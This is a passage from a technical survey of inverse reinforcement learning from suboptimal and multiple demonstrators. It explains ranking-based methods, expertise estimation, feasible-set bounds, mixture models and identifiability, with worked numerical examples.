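Simply pooling their behaviour wastes this evidence. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) show in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* that if everyone contributes the same number of demonstrations, maximum-entropy IRL on the pooled data matches the demonstrators' average feature counts, so the learned policy earns exactly their average reward. If one walker reaches the library on 90% of mornings and two others each reach it on 30%, the learned policy reaches it on 50%.

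### Learning from better and worse attempts

The first methods to do much better than their demonstrators on complex tasks used rankings. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, which starts with a set of attempts that someone has ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives each state a reward r(s), and training adjusts the network until better attempts have higher totals. The assumed probability that attempt j ranks above attempt i is

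exp(Σ r(s) over j) / (exp(Σ r(s) over i) + exp(Σ r(s) over j))

This is the Boltzmann formula applied to whole attempts instead of single actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy to maximize the learned reward.

For example, a simulated robot might be meant to run as far as it can but cover only 1, 2 and 3 metres in three attempts. Standard IRL looks for a reward that makes all three attempts nearly optimal, so it may infer a reward for stopping after about 2 metres. Ranking the attempts from worst to best instead favours a reward that rises with distance, and training a policy on that reward encourages it to run further than 3 metres. A ranking also rules out constant rewards.

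Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, training it on attempts by a partly trained program, ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best attempt in seven games and more than doubled that attempt's score in four. In Breakout, the score rose from 32 to 221. In Hero, T-REX scored nothing, although the best attempt had earned 13,235 points. The largest gain, from 800 to over 32,000 points in Q\*bert, came from a repeatable trick that none of the demonstrations contained. The learned reward for that game predicted true scores poorly, so the high score is weak evidence that T-REX recovered the goal.

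T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games even when it learned from imperfect rankings. Crowd workers made these rankings by comparing videos of the attempts, and their rankings agreed with the true scores on only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. But the researchers had told the workers what each game was about. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, a ranking is a normative assumption supplied by whoever does the ranking.

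D-REX, which Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, produces its own ranking. It trains a network to copy the demonstrator, then replaces a growing share of the copy's actions with random ones. It ranks runs with fewer random actions higher and passes the ranking to T-REX. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. In one, a simulated running robot improved from 188 to 973 points.

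According to the same paper, the learned policy is guaranteed to outperform the demonstrator if the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return by more than the sum of two terms. The first measures how far the learned policy's feature counts are from the optimal ones. The second is 2e/(1 − γ), where e is the largest error in the learned reward for any state. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the second term is 0.2. The condition is easier to meet with a poor demonstrator than with a good one, because the poor demonstrator's shortfall is larger.

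D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, which loses information. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, prove that with three runs, D-REX's training objective places the middle run's total reward halfway between the other two, whether 1% or 50% of its actions were random. In ten simulated environments, they found that performance falls along an S-shaped curve as noise increases. Their method, self-supervised reward regression, estimates this curve for each task and trains the reward to match it. In three simulated robot tasks, the learned rewards correlated with the true ones at about 0.95, compared with about 0.75 for D-REX. They also used the method to teach a robot a table tennis stroke, which it played with 32% more speed and 40% more topspin than the people who demonstrated it.

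Random noise is a crude way to imitate bad performance. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* that the harm noise does depends on whether it comes at a critical moment, and that random actions do not cover all the ways of doing a task badly.

A more basic problem is that noise makes behaviour worse only if the demonstrator does better than chance. The walker who wants to give up pastries but takes the bakery route on 80% of mornings would do better by choosing at random, which would reduce that figure to 50%. D-REX would still rank the noisier mornings lower and infer that the bakery route is better.

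### Estimating each demonstrator's bias and noise

Beliaev and Pedarsani's method, IRLEED, needs no ranking. It assumes that everyone shares a true reward θ·f(s,a), a weighted sum of features, but that demonstrator i acts on a distorted version of it:

r_i(s,a) = (θ + b_i)·f(s,a)

π_i(a|s) ∝ exp(β_i Q_i(s,a))

Here b_i is the person's bias, β_i is their reliability, and Q_i is the soft value of an action under r_i. IRLEED's predecessor, a 2022 imitation method called ILEED, estimated only each person's reliability. It treated errors as random choices and ignored how actions affect later states.

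IRLEED fits all the parameters together by maximum likelihood, extending the maximum-entropy loop. In each round, it finds the difference between each person's actual feature counts and those of their modelled policy, then makes three adjustments:

1. Move b_i in the direction of this difference.
2. Move θ in the direction of the sum of everyone's differences, with more weight on people who have a high β_i.
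3. Lower β_i if the modelled person earns more than the real one under the estimated r_i, and raise it if the modelled person earns less.

The likelihood depends only on the sum θ + b_i, so it cannot determine how much of a person's behaviour comes from the shared goal. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that the model could fit everyone's behaviour with biases alone, leaving θ at zero, so they add a penalty on large biases.

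For example, three walkers would each be better off by 1 on route A, but their biases of +1, +0.5 and −1.5 make them act as if A were better by 2, 1.5 and −0.5. With β = 1, they take A on 88%, 82% and 38% of mornings. Given enough data and a light penalty on squared biases, the best estimate of the shared reward is the average of 2, 1.5 and −0.5, which is the correct value of 1. Pooling the mornings as if they came from one person gives 0.81.

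The average is correct only because the biases cancel. If each walker also had a bias of 2 towards route B, they would act as if A were better by 0, −0.5 and −2.5. The average would be −1, and IRLEED would infer that the shared goal favoured B. Adding more walkers with the same bias would not correct this error.

In Beliaev and Pedarsani's grid experiments, the biases did tend to cancel, because a program drew them independently from a distribution centred on zero. Across 121 combinations of bias and noise, IRLEED earned on average 30.3% more reward than maximum-entropy IRL. The advantage was largest when demonstrators acted consistently on strongly biased rewards. In Lunar Lander, with noisy, biased demonstrators, IRLEED trained without playing the game and earned 1.34 times the best demonstrator's reward, compared with 0.84 times for ILEED and 0.81 times for a standard IRL method.

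Results with real people were more modest. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined games by human players with games by a trained program. In Space Invaders, IRLEED scored 910 points and the standard method scored 755, both well below the demonstrations, which averaged 1,285 points for the program and 1,801 for the humans. They offer no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than standard IRL, and they examined the recovered reward only in the grid experiments.

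A more recent method, which Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) present in *Imitating the Imperfect*, directly uses the differences between people. It assumes that each person's data mix optimal and inferior behaviour, and that people differ only in the proportions. The method trains a classifier to guess who performed each action. If one person turns left at a fork on 90% of mornings and another on 30%, a left turn probably came from the first. The method uses these guesses to work out which actions belong together and to estimate how much of each person's behaviour falls into each group.

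It cannot identify the good group. Perhaps left is correct and the first person is skilled, or perhaps left is wrong and the second person is skilled. This is a form of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann found between a reward and its opposite, and adding demonstrators does not remove it. Pan and colleagues resolve it by asking an expert about at least one action. With that help, their method performed about as well as training on only the optimal part of the data, even when just 5% to 15% of each person's behaviour was optimal. But everyone in this model makes the same kinds of mistakes, which excludes demonstrators with different specialities.

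### Setting limits with known levels of skill

Expertise estimation produces a single reward, while feasible-set methods keep every reward consistent with what the observer knows. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) starts with one optimal expert and adds others known to come within a given amount of the best possible value in every state.

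The walker from the first examples, who always takes the side street and goes on to the library, is such an optimal expert. With the bakery worth 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, this behaviour fits any library reward L above 2.22. Suppose a second walker has the same goal but always visits the bakery, and is known to lose at most 0.7 by doing so. That loss is 0.9L − 2, so L can be at most 3. The suboptimal walker therefore adds an upper limit to the lower limit from the optimal one, which leaves L between 2.22 and 3.

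A suboptimal expert adds information about the shared goal only if they act differently from the optimal expert and are known to lose little reward by doing so. If their loss could be any size, their behavior adds nothing to what the optimal expert already shows.

Using the extra information can also require more data. Suppose the second walker goes to the bakery on only 10% of mornings and is known to lose at most 0.07 on average. The limit on L is still 3, but it now depends on estimating the 10% accurately. If the walker goes there on 5% of the mornings in a small sample, the estimated limit rises to 3.8. Poiani and colleagues prove that adding suboptimal experts never reduces the amount of data needed to estimate the feasible set, and can greatly increase it when those experts take some actions rarely.

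### Doing without an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert. They describe demonstrator k's behaviour by d_k, the discounted share of time spent on each combination of state and action. The total reward is then r·d_k, the reward of each combination multiplied by its share. A reward r stays in the feasible set if, for every demonstrator,

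(the largest r·d that any policy can achieve) − r·d_k ≤ ε_k

where ε_k is a known upper bound on that person's loss. To fix the scale, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one. All the constraints are linear, which means that a standard linear program can search the set.

Suppose that Ana and Ben both walk to the library, and that each knows one shortcut. Ana takes a shortcut on the first half of the walk and the main road on the second. Ben takes the main road first and then a shortcut that Ana has never noticed. Each shortcut is really better than the main road by 1, so both of them lose 1 compared with someone who takes both shortcuts. The observer knows that neither loses more than 1, but does not know x and y, the advantages of the first and second shortcuts. (For simplicity, the example ignores discounting and leaves the rewards unnormalised.)

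| x | y | Ana's loss | Ben's loss | In the feasible set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | −5 | 0 | 6 | No |
| −5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

If the observer had seen only Ana, the second shortcut could have been a terrible route that she was right to avoid. Ben's walk rules that out, because he would then lose 6 by taking it. Ana's walk likewise rules out a terrible first shortcut.

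Two demonstrators still leave some ambiguity, because the last row, which describes people who slightly prefer the main roads, fits the bounds as well as the true reward does. To choose among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues use a baseline policy that the observer knows or assumes to be much worse than the demonstrators. They pick the feasible reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of the baseline on average. If the baseline is someone who takes only main roads, Ana is ahead by x and Ben by y. The average lead is largest at x = y = 1, which is the true reward. The best plan under that reward takes both shortcuts, although nobody demonstrated that. Maximum-entropy IRL fitted to the pooled walks would infer that x and y are both zero, because each shortcut appears in half of the walks.

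### What the recovery theorems require

Kim and colleagues measure the mismatch between the feasible set and the true goal as the most that truly optimal behaviour could lose under any reward still in the set. They prove two limits on this mismatch, both assuming that the bounds ε_k are correct.

The first limit is useful when the demonstrators are good, at least in combination. For any mixture of their behaviours, the mismatch is at most the mixture's distance from optimal behaviour plus the average of the demonstrators' bounds, weighted in the same proportions as the mixture. This limit is not very informative for Ana and Ben, because no mixture of their walks takes both shortcuts every time.

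The second limit does not require any demonstrator to be close to optimal, but together the demonstrators must rule out every seriously wrong reward, meaning one under which optimal behaviour would lose more than δ. For each such reward, the theorem requires a demonstrator who meets two conditions. Their loss under some correct reward must be within δ of their bound, and they must be further behind optimal behaviour under the wrong reward than under that correct one. Their loss under the wrong reward then exceeds their bound, which removes that reward from the set. If every seriously wrong reward has such a demonstrator, the mismatch is at most δ.

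Ana and Ben do not satisfy this condition, since the reward in the last row of the table remains possible. A third walker who took each shortcut three times in four would rule it out. That walker's true loss is 0.5, but it would be 1.5 if both shortcuts were worse than the main road by 1. The theorem also requires nearly exact bounds, since a demonstrator whose true loss is far below their bound rules out few rewards.

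Kim and colleagues construct two examples in which older approaches fail and theirs succeeds. In one, a single person almost always makes the best choice and a large crowd always makes a different one. Maximum-entropy IRL infers that the crowd's choice is best, even if it assigns the crowd a lower β in advance.

The other counterexample is aimed at T-REX and D-REX. One person always goes to the library, the best option. Two others go to the bakery on 99% of mornings and to the library on the rest, and a fourth stays at home. The ranking method is given only that each of the first three does better than the fourth. If the rewards must be non-negative and sum to one, it puts the entire reward on the bakery, because two of the three comparisons mostly concern the bakery. The feasible-set method gets the right answer, but it is also given that the library-goer is optimal. If the ranking also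 compared the library-goer with the two bakery-goers, the ranking method would put the entire reward on the library. The example is therefore mainly evidence that an incomplete ranking can lead to the wrong answer.

### Twenty demonstrators with one shortcut each

Kim and colleagues tested their feasible-set method on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that served as shortcuts to a goal. Each demonstrator knew one portal and otherwise took the best route that ignored portals. Performance was measured by the loss of truly optimal behaviour under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 random maps. With one demonstrator, the loss was 0.389 for the feasible-set method and 0.564 for maximum-entropy IRL. With all 20, it fell to 0.043 for the feasible-set method but only to 0.550 for maximum-entropy IRL.

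In another version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the one before, so the twentieth was optimal. The feasible-set score fell from 0.428 to 0.002, and the maximum-entropy score from 0.594 to 0.330. This fits the theory, because maximum-entropy IRL improved when better demonstrators joined, but hardly at all when the new ones knew different things but were no better.

A constant reward would get a perfect score of zero. Choosing the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a worse baseline guards against this weakness, but a low score still does not guarantee that a policy trained on the recovered reward would find the portals.

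The team also applied the method to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems that required one to five calls to tools such as "add" or "multiply". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The team then measured how often the trained model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. This win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five, and averaged 0.702. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

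That comparison gives the feasible-set method an advantage. Its baseline was an answer in which every tool was "unknown", so the researchers had in effect built in the information that the demonstrators' characteristic mistake was bad. Maximum-entropy IRL did not have this information. It also used the same fixed β for every demonstrator in both experiments, so neither experiment shows how the feasible-set method compares with IRLEED, which estimates biases and reliability from the data.

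### When the bounds are wrong

Feasible-set methods use a number for how badly each demonstrator performs instead of a model of how people err. An observer who doesn't know the goal can't measure that number. Poiani and colleagues give the example of a racing team that employs professionals, test drivers and trainees. The team can measure how much slower its trainees are, but only because it already knows that speed is the goal.

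A bound that is too loose makes the demonstrations less informative. If the observer allows Ana and Ben to lose up to 3 each, the selection rule gives x = y = 3, which exaggerates the value of the shortcuts but still leads to the right route.

Underestimating someone's loss is worse, because it can rule out the true goal. If the observer wrongly believes that Ana is optimal and sets her bound to zero, they infer that the second shortcut is no better than the main road, since otherwise she would have taken it. The selection rule then picks x = 1 and y = 0, so Ben's discovery has no effect. If both bounds are zero, the observer concludes that neither shortcut makes a difference.

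The observer won't see a contradiction after such a mistake, because a constant reward satisfies every bound and the feasible set is therefore never empty. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance on separate data. That check requires some independent measure of the goal.

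### When the demonstrators share a mistake, or do not share a goal

Correct bounds do not help if everyone makes the same mistake. Suppose a group of walkers are trying to give up pastries, but each takes the bakery route on 80% of mornings. The other route is better by 1, so each walker loses 0.8 on average, and the observer knows this bound exactly. If the bakery route were better, the walkers would be wrong on only 20% of mornings, so it could be better by as much as 4 without their average loss exceeding 0.8. The feasible set therefore runs from the bakery route being better by 4 to the other route being better by 1. With random choice as the baseline, the selection rule wrongly picks the bakery route as better by 4.

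Another walker with the same habit only repeats a constraint the observer already has. But a walker who took the bakery route on only 20% of mornings, and was known to lose at most 0.2, would reduce that route's largest possible advantage from 4 to 0.25. How much a group reveals depends on how differently its members err, so a large group with one shared weakness provides little more information than a single member.

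All these methods also assume that the demonstrators share a goal. Suppose Ana wants the library, Ben wants the bakery, and both choose perfectly. If the observer bounds each person's loss at 0.1, the inferred values of the two places can differ by at most 0.1, so the observer wrongly concludes that neither person cares much where they go. IRLEED would reach a similar conclusion by averaging their opposite preferences, and would treat what each person wants as a bias. With nine people like Ana and one like Ben, the average would favour the library, and Ben's goal would look like a mistake. A ranking would reflect the goal of whoever compared the attempts. To represent both Ana and Ben correctly, the observer needs a model with more than one reward.

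## How can several goals be separated when the data do not say who wanted what?

Suppose drivers have to get past an obstacle in the middle of a road. The data record only each driver's position x at the obstacle, which is −1 on the left, 0 if the driver hits it and 1 on the right. Half the drivers pass on the left and half on the right, so nobody hits the obstacle. An observer applies maximum entropy IRL and assumes that the reward is some weight multiplied by x. The model has to match the drivers' average position, which is 0, and any weight other than zero would shift its average to one side. The observer therefore infers a weight of zero. All three positions then have the same reward, so the model predicts that a driver will hit the obstacle with probability 1/3.

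Adding x² as a second feature, with weight w, solves this problem by giving the reward two peaks, one on each side of the road. The probability of hitting the obstacle becomes 1/(1 + 2eʷ). Since no driver hit it, the largest available w fits the data best, and even w = 5 reduces the probability to 0.3%.

But it is still a single reward, and it describes drivers who do not care which side they take. If every driver really has a favourite side, a car that uses this reward will choose the wrong side for half its passengers. Repeated trips would reveal the mistake. Over ten trips, the single reward predicts that only one driver in 512 will take the same side every time, whereas drivers with a favourite side always would.

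Multi-intention IRL tries to infer a separate reward for each goal. If every demonstration were labelled with the goal it served, the observer could run ordinary IRL on each group. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) explains why such labels are often missing. In a driving dataset, for instance, it is unclear which journeys to call aggressive and which timid. Sorting the journeys by driver leaves little data for each driver, and it can still mix goals because a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry.

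### Grouping demonstrations by the reward that explains them

A mixture model assumes that each demonstration ξ comes from one of K goals, without saying which. Goal k has a reward R_k and accounts for an unknown share ρ_k of the demonstrations, so the probability of a demonstration is

P(ξ) = Σ ρ_k P(ξ | R_k), summing over the K goals

The observer faces a circular problem. Knowing which demonstrations belong together would make it easy to infer the rewards, and knowing the rewards would make it easy to sort the demonstrations. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, solve it with expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard algorithm for data with missing labels. It starts from random rewards and shares, then alternates between two steps:

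1. For each demonstration, calculate the probability that it came from each goal, given the current rewards and shares. These probabilities are called responsibilities.
2. Set each goal's share to its average responsibility, and refit its reward by ordinary IRL, with each demonstration weighted by its responsibility.

For example, suppose a demonstration has probability 0.6 under the first reward and 0.2 under the second, and the two goals currently have equal shares. The first goal's responsibility is 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75, and the second's is 0.25. When the algorithm refits the rewards, the demonstration counts as three quarters of a demonstration for the first goal and one quarter for the second.

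Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested this on a small grid with puddles between the start and the goal. Five of the 12 demonstrations came from an expert who avoided the puddles, and seven from one who ignored them. After one round, the algorithm assigned the clearest paths to the right experts. It gave one of the second expert's paths a 30% chance of belonging to the first expert, which is reasonable because someone who ignores puddles can miss them by luck. The researchers allowed for five goals, and the algorithm found two distinct policies and three copies of them.

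The grouping also helps with a new demonstrator. The observer applies Bayes' theorem to a short record of the newcomer's behaviour to find the probability that they belong to each group, averages the groups' rewards using these probabilities as weights, and plans with that average. This plan has the highest expected reward given the uncertainty about the goal. Suppose a passenger's favourite side of the road is worth 1, the other side 0 and the obstacle −10. If the passenger has a 75% chance of preferring the left, the averaged reward is 0.75 for the left, 0.25 for the right and −10 for the obstacle. Even if the chances were equal, the car would avoid the obstacle, because it averages rewards rather than positions. But the average makes sense only if the rewards are on the same scale. If one group chooses more carefully than another and the observer assumes the same β for both, the careful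 group's inferred rewards will be larger and count for more.

In a second experiment, a person drove a simulated car in four styles, each of which involved either avoiding or causing collisions and either staying on the road or not. The task was to act on the goal behind a new drive in one of these styles. Grouping the earlier drives worked better than learning from the new drive alone or treating all the drives as the work of one driver.

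*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) applied EM to data from 53 real students who had learned well from a tutoring program. The program let them choose whether the next problem would be fully worked, partly worked or left for them to solve. Grouping the students by inferred reward predicted their choices better than using the same method with a single reward. Nobody knew the students' goals, so this is evidence that grouping improves prediction, but not that the groups correspond to goals. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues described earlier, the model that predicted behaviour best had learned almost nothing about the reward.

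### How many goals are there?

EM needs the number of goals, or at least an upper limit, in advance, and it can settle on a poor grouping that no small adjustment improves. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) makes EM less dependent on a random start by clustering the demonstrations by their features and starting from those clusters.

Bayesian methods can avoid fixing the number of goals in advance. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) estimates a separate reward for each demonstration and links the rewards through a shared prior, so that each estimate can draw on the others. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) instead sorts the demonstrations into groups, using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups. A demonstration joins an existing group with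 prior probability proportional to the group's size, and starts a new group with prior probability proportional to a constant α. For example, if nine demonstrations form groups of six and three, and α is 1, a tenth joins the larger group with probability 0.6, joins the smaller with probability 0.3 and starts a new group with probability 0.1.

Their algorithm repeatedly proposes moving a demonstration to a group drawn from this prior. If the proposed group's reward makes the demonstration more probable than its current group's reward does, the algorithm always accepts the move. Otherwise, it accepts with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one, so it accepts a move from a likelihood of 0.6 to one of 0.2 a third of the time. Occasionally accepting a worse fit helps the algorithm escape poor groupings. Between these moves, it adjusts each group's reward in a similar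 way.

Choi and Kim compared the methods on a simulated highway, using three short drives from each of three drivers. For each driver, they measured the regret of following the policy that is best under the inferred reward.

| Method | Groups found (true number: 3) | Regret on the original drives | Regret on a new drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Bayesian IRL for each drive | Not applicable | 0.52 | 0.41 |
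| EM, at most 3 groups | 2.2 | 4.53 | 4.14 |
| EM, at most 6 groups | 3.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform reward prior | 3.3 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet process, normal reward prior | 3.1 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

EM did worst when given the correct number of goals, because it often merged two drivers into one group and had no spare group to correct the mistake. Both versions of EM also had higher average regret than analysing each drive separately.

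The Dirichlet process method also worked on a harder problem, the video game *Mario Bros*, where four players differed in whether they collected coins and killed enemies. It put 11 of the 12 games in groups that matched the players, although it split one player's games into two groups. EM's groups did not match the players even after 100 restarts.

The inferred number of groups depends on α as well as on the data. With α = 1, the expected number under the prior alone is about three for 12 demonstrations and about five for 100. A larger α raises the expected number. The prior matters less when there are many clear demonstrations, but the *Mario* test had only three games per player.

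Another approach is to group demonstrations by how they look before inferring any rewards. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) trains a neural network to place similar movements close together, finds clusters without specifying their number, and then runs IRL on each cluster. In three of the five simulated robot tasks, the clusters matched the intended modes perfectly.

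In a fourth task, where a jointed arm had to reach a target, the method found 12 clusters although the researchers had set only six goals. Each goal had split in two, because the arm could reach the same target with its elbow bent either way. The true reward depended only on the distance between fingertip and target, so the two clusters reflected different strategies for one goal. Mone and colleagues could partly reverse the split by combining the rewards of the paired clusters and taking the higher value for each movement. On a scale where 0 means that two rewards are equivalent, this reduced the average distance from the true reward from 0.71 to 0.54. The combination required knowing which clusters belonged together. (A later section examines how to tell different goals apart from different skills and mistakes.)

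### Goals that change partway through

Methods that assign a whole demonstration to one goal fail when the demonstrator changes goals partway through. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) took a step towards handling this by dividing the observations into small groups and finding a simple reward for each, instead of one complicated reward for all of them.

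Later methods also model when the goal changes. In the simplest version, the next goal depends only on the current one, which leaves out causes that build up over time, such as hunger or frustration. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, or PRISM, use a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. At each step i, the network gives every goal k a weight f_k. The responsibility of goal k for the action taken at that step is

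f_k π_k(a_i|s_i) / Σ f_j π_j(a_i|s_i), summing over all goals j

This is the same update as in EM, but it applies to one step instead of a whole demonstration, and its weights depend on the history. Suppose a mouse takes an action with a probability of 0.6 if it wants water and 0.2 if it wants to go home. With equal weights, water's responsibility for the action would be 0.75. But if the mouse has just drunk, the network might give a weight of 0.9 to going home and 0.1 to water. The responsibility of going home would then be 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.06) = 0.75.

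Sheng and colleagues first tested PRISM on a simulated traveller heading for one corner of a grid. Each time the traveller met a barrier, its chance of giving up and turning back rose by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. PRISM's estimate of the traveller's intention followed this growing frustration. Its error in estimating the value of each position was 2.40 for the original goal and 5.60 for turning back, compared with 2.51 and 6.12 for a method in which the next goal depends only on the current one. The difference for the original goal is smaller than the variation between runs, and the difference for turning back is only slightly larger than that variation. A single-reward method had a lower error for the original goal (2.06) but a higher one for turning back (6.74).

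Ten thirsty mice explored a dark maze with 127 positions, where each mouse could get water in one place, at most once every 90 seconds. With three goals, PRISM inferred one reward that led to the water, one that led back to the entrance and one that spread the mouse's movements across the maze. The changes between goals coincided with visits to the water and the entrance. This is some evidence that the goals are real, because those places have an obvious meaning for a thirsty mouse.

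Sheng and colleagues still had to judge how many goals to use. On held-out maze data, the log-likelihood (higher is better) rose from −0.87 with one goal to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. The gains became smaller after three goals, and the researchers chose three partly because the maze had two obvious purposes. On recordings of people controlling a robot arm, the log-likelihood rose from −2.52 with one goal to −1.17 with four and −0.82 with six, without levelling off. The researchers reported four goals, which they named approaching or leaving, grasping, carrying and idling, because with five or more the segments were too short to interpret.

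In the maze test, a rising score is weak evidence for extra goals, because the network's input at each step included the action taken at that step. The network could therefore select a goal to fit that action. Adding goals lets it match more actions this way, even if the demonstrator doesn't have those goals.

### When different mixtures produce the same data

All these methods can find a set of goals that fits the data, but it may not be the only set that does. Statisticians call this the identifiability problem. If two mixtures produce the same distribution of observations, more data of the same kind will never separate them.

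In the earlier town, two people in three always want the library and the rest always want the bakery. An observer sees each person's destination once and runs EM with two kinds of walker. The starting guess is that both kinds are equally common and that they go to the library on 60% and 20% of mornings. EM then gives the first kind a responsibility of 0.75 for each person who goes to the library, as in the earlier example, and 1/3 for each person who goes to the bakery. After one round, the first kind makes up 61% of the town and goes to the library on 82% of mornings, while the second goes there on 43%. Together, they go to the library 67% of the time, which matches the data, so EM stops. This mixture fits the data but is wrong, and a different starting guess would have led to a different mixture.

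Seeing each person twice is still not enough in general. Compare two towns:

- In the first, half the people go to the library on 90% of mornings and half on 30%.
- In the second, four people in five go to the library on 75% of mornings and the rest never go.

In both towns, 45% of people go to the library on both mornings, 30% go once and 25% do not go at all. An observer of the first town would conclude that half the people prefer the bakery, but in the second town only a fifth do.

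A third morning separates the two towns, because 37.8% of people in the first go to the library all three times, compared with 33.8% in the second. Three mornings are the minimum because a mixture of two kinds of walker has three unknown numbers, one share and two probabilities, and two mornings provide only two independent facts. A third morning brings the total to three. In the town where each person always wants the same thing, EM with three mornings per person and the same starting guess moves its estimates to 95% and 7% after one round, then quickly approaches the correct 100% and 0%.

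Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, show that observing the same person repeatedly can separate larger numbers of types too. Three observations per person are enough in a simple case where the environment works the same way for every type. The observable conditions, such as the weather, must take at least as many different values as there are types, and they must affect the types' choices differently enough. If a person's previous choice also affects the next one, six observations can be enough, provided the process stays the same over time and depends only on the most recent period.

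Repeated observation helps only if the observer knows which choices came from the same person and that person keeps the same goal throughout. It recovers each type's choice probabilities, but the observer still needs a behavioural model to infer a reward from them. The shaping ambiguity described earlier also applies to each type separately.

A long demonstration is also a series of choices by one person, so EM can group paths through a field of puddles even though it fails with single trips to the library. Grouping gets easier when there are more steps at which the goals would lead to different actions.

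### From comparisons to rankings

People often find it easier to compare demonstrations than to give them. Myers and colleagues use the example of a robot that must put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf has some space but usually holds cooked meals. The middle shelf is for fruit but is so full that something may fall off. The bottom shelf has plenty of room but usually holds toys. People reasonably disagree about which shelf is best.

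Suppose that half of the people value the top, middle and bottom shelves at 2, 1 and 0, and the other half value them at 0, 1 and 2. If each anonymous person compares one pair of shelves, following the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, then each shelf in a pair has exactly a 50% chance of being chosen. This would also be true if everyone were indifferent, so no number of these comparisons can distinguish two opposing groups from a single group with no preference.

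Asking each person for a full ranking can distinguish them. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a person picks their top choice by the Boltzmann formula, then picks again from what remains, until nothing is left:

P(ranking) = the product, over each pick, of exp(R(picked item)) / Σ exp(R(item)), summing over the items still available

Someone in the first group ranks the shelves top, middle, bottom with probability 0.665 × 0.731, or about 49%. Someone in the second group does so with probability 2%. The mixture therefore produces this order about 26% of the time, compared with 17% for an indifferent population.

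However, three items are not enough to separate every pair of groups. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that a mixture of k such groups is not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 items or fewer. For two groups, four items are enough.

For more groups, they prove a weaker but more useful result. Rankings of K items are generically enough to identify M groups if

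M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. "Generically" means that exceptions exist, but rewards drawn at random would almost never produce one. The guarantee covers two groups when there are six items, six groups when there are eight, and 24 when there are ten. The condition is sufficient but not always necessary, since four items are enough for two groups.

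The factorial makes sense if we treat a ranking as several observations of the same person. Under the Plackett–Luce model, a person's ordering of some items is independent of their ordering of any others. A ranking of six items therefore contains three independent observations, the order within each of three pairs, much like watching someone choose between the library and the bakery on three mornings. Each observation has two possible outcomes. With eight items, the observer can use two sets of three and one pair. Each set of three has 3! = 6 possible orders, enough to separate six groups.

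Complete rankings take effort to give, and simpler questions can sometimes replace them. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) describes several kinds of partial rankings that are enough to identify two groups when there are four or more items. These include each person's top three items, or their top two together with comparisons of every pair.

A third kind needs only one choice from each person, provided that different people choose from sets of two, three and four items. The shelf example shows why varying the number of options helps. When the mixed group chooses from all three shelves, people pick the middle one only 24% of the time and each of the others 38% of the time, even though the middle shelf ties with each of the others in pairwise comparisons. A single group that follows the Boltzmann formula cannot produce this pattern, because the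 formula keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two options the same whatever else is available.

That inference depends heavily on the Boltzmann formula. The same answers could come from a single group of people who tend to avoid the middle one of three options. The observer would then mistake a systematic error for a difference in goals. Inferring goals from rankings has a similar weakness, because the Plackett–Luce model also assumes that the Boltzmann formula holds at every pick.

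### Learning two goals from rankings

Myers and colleagues turned the result on rankings into a method for robots. They assume a known number of goals, M, each with a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The method starts with a prior over the weights and each goal's share of the rankings. It updates this prior by Bayes' theorem after each ranking, without knowing which goal produced it. They also extended the identifiability result from one fixed list of K items to many lists drawn from a larger collection, so that the method can choose which items to ask about.

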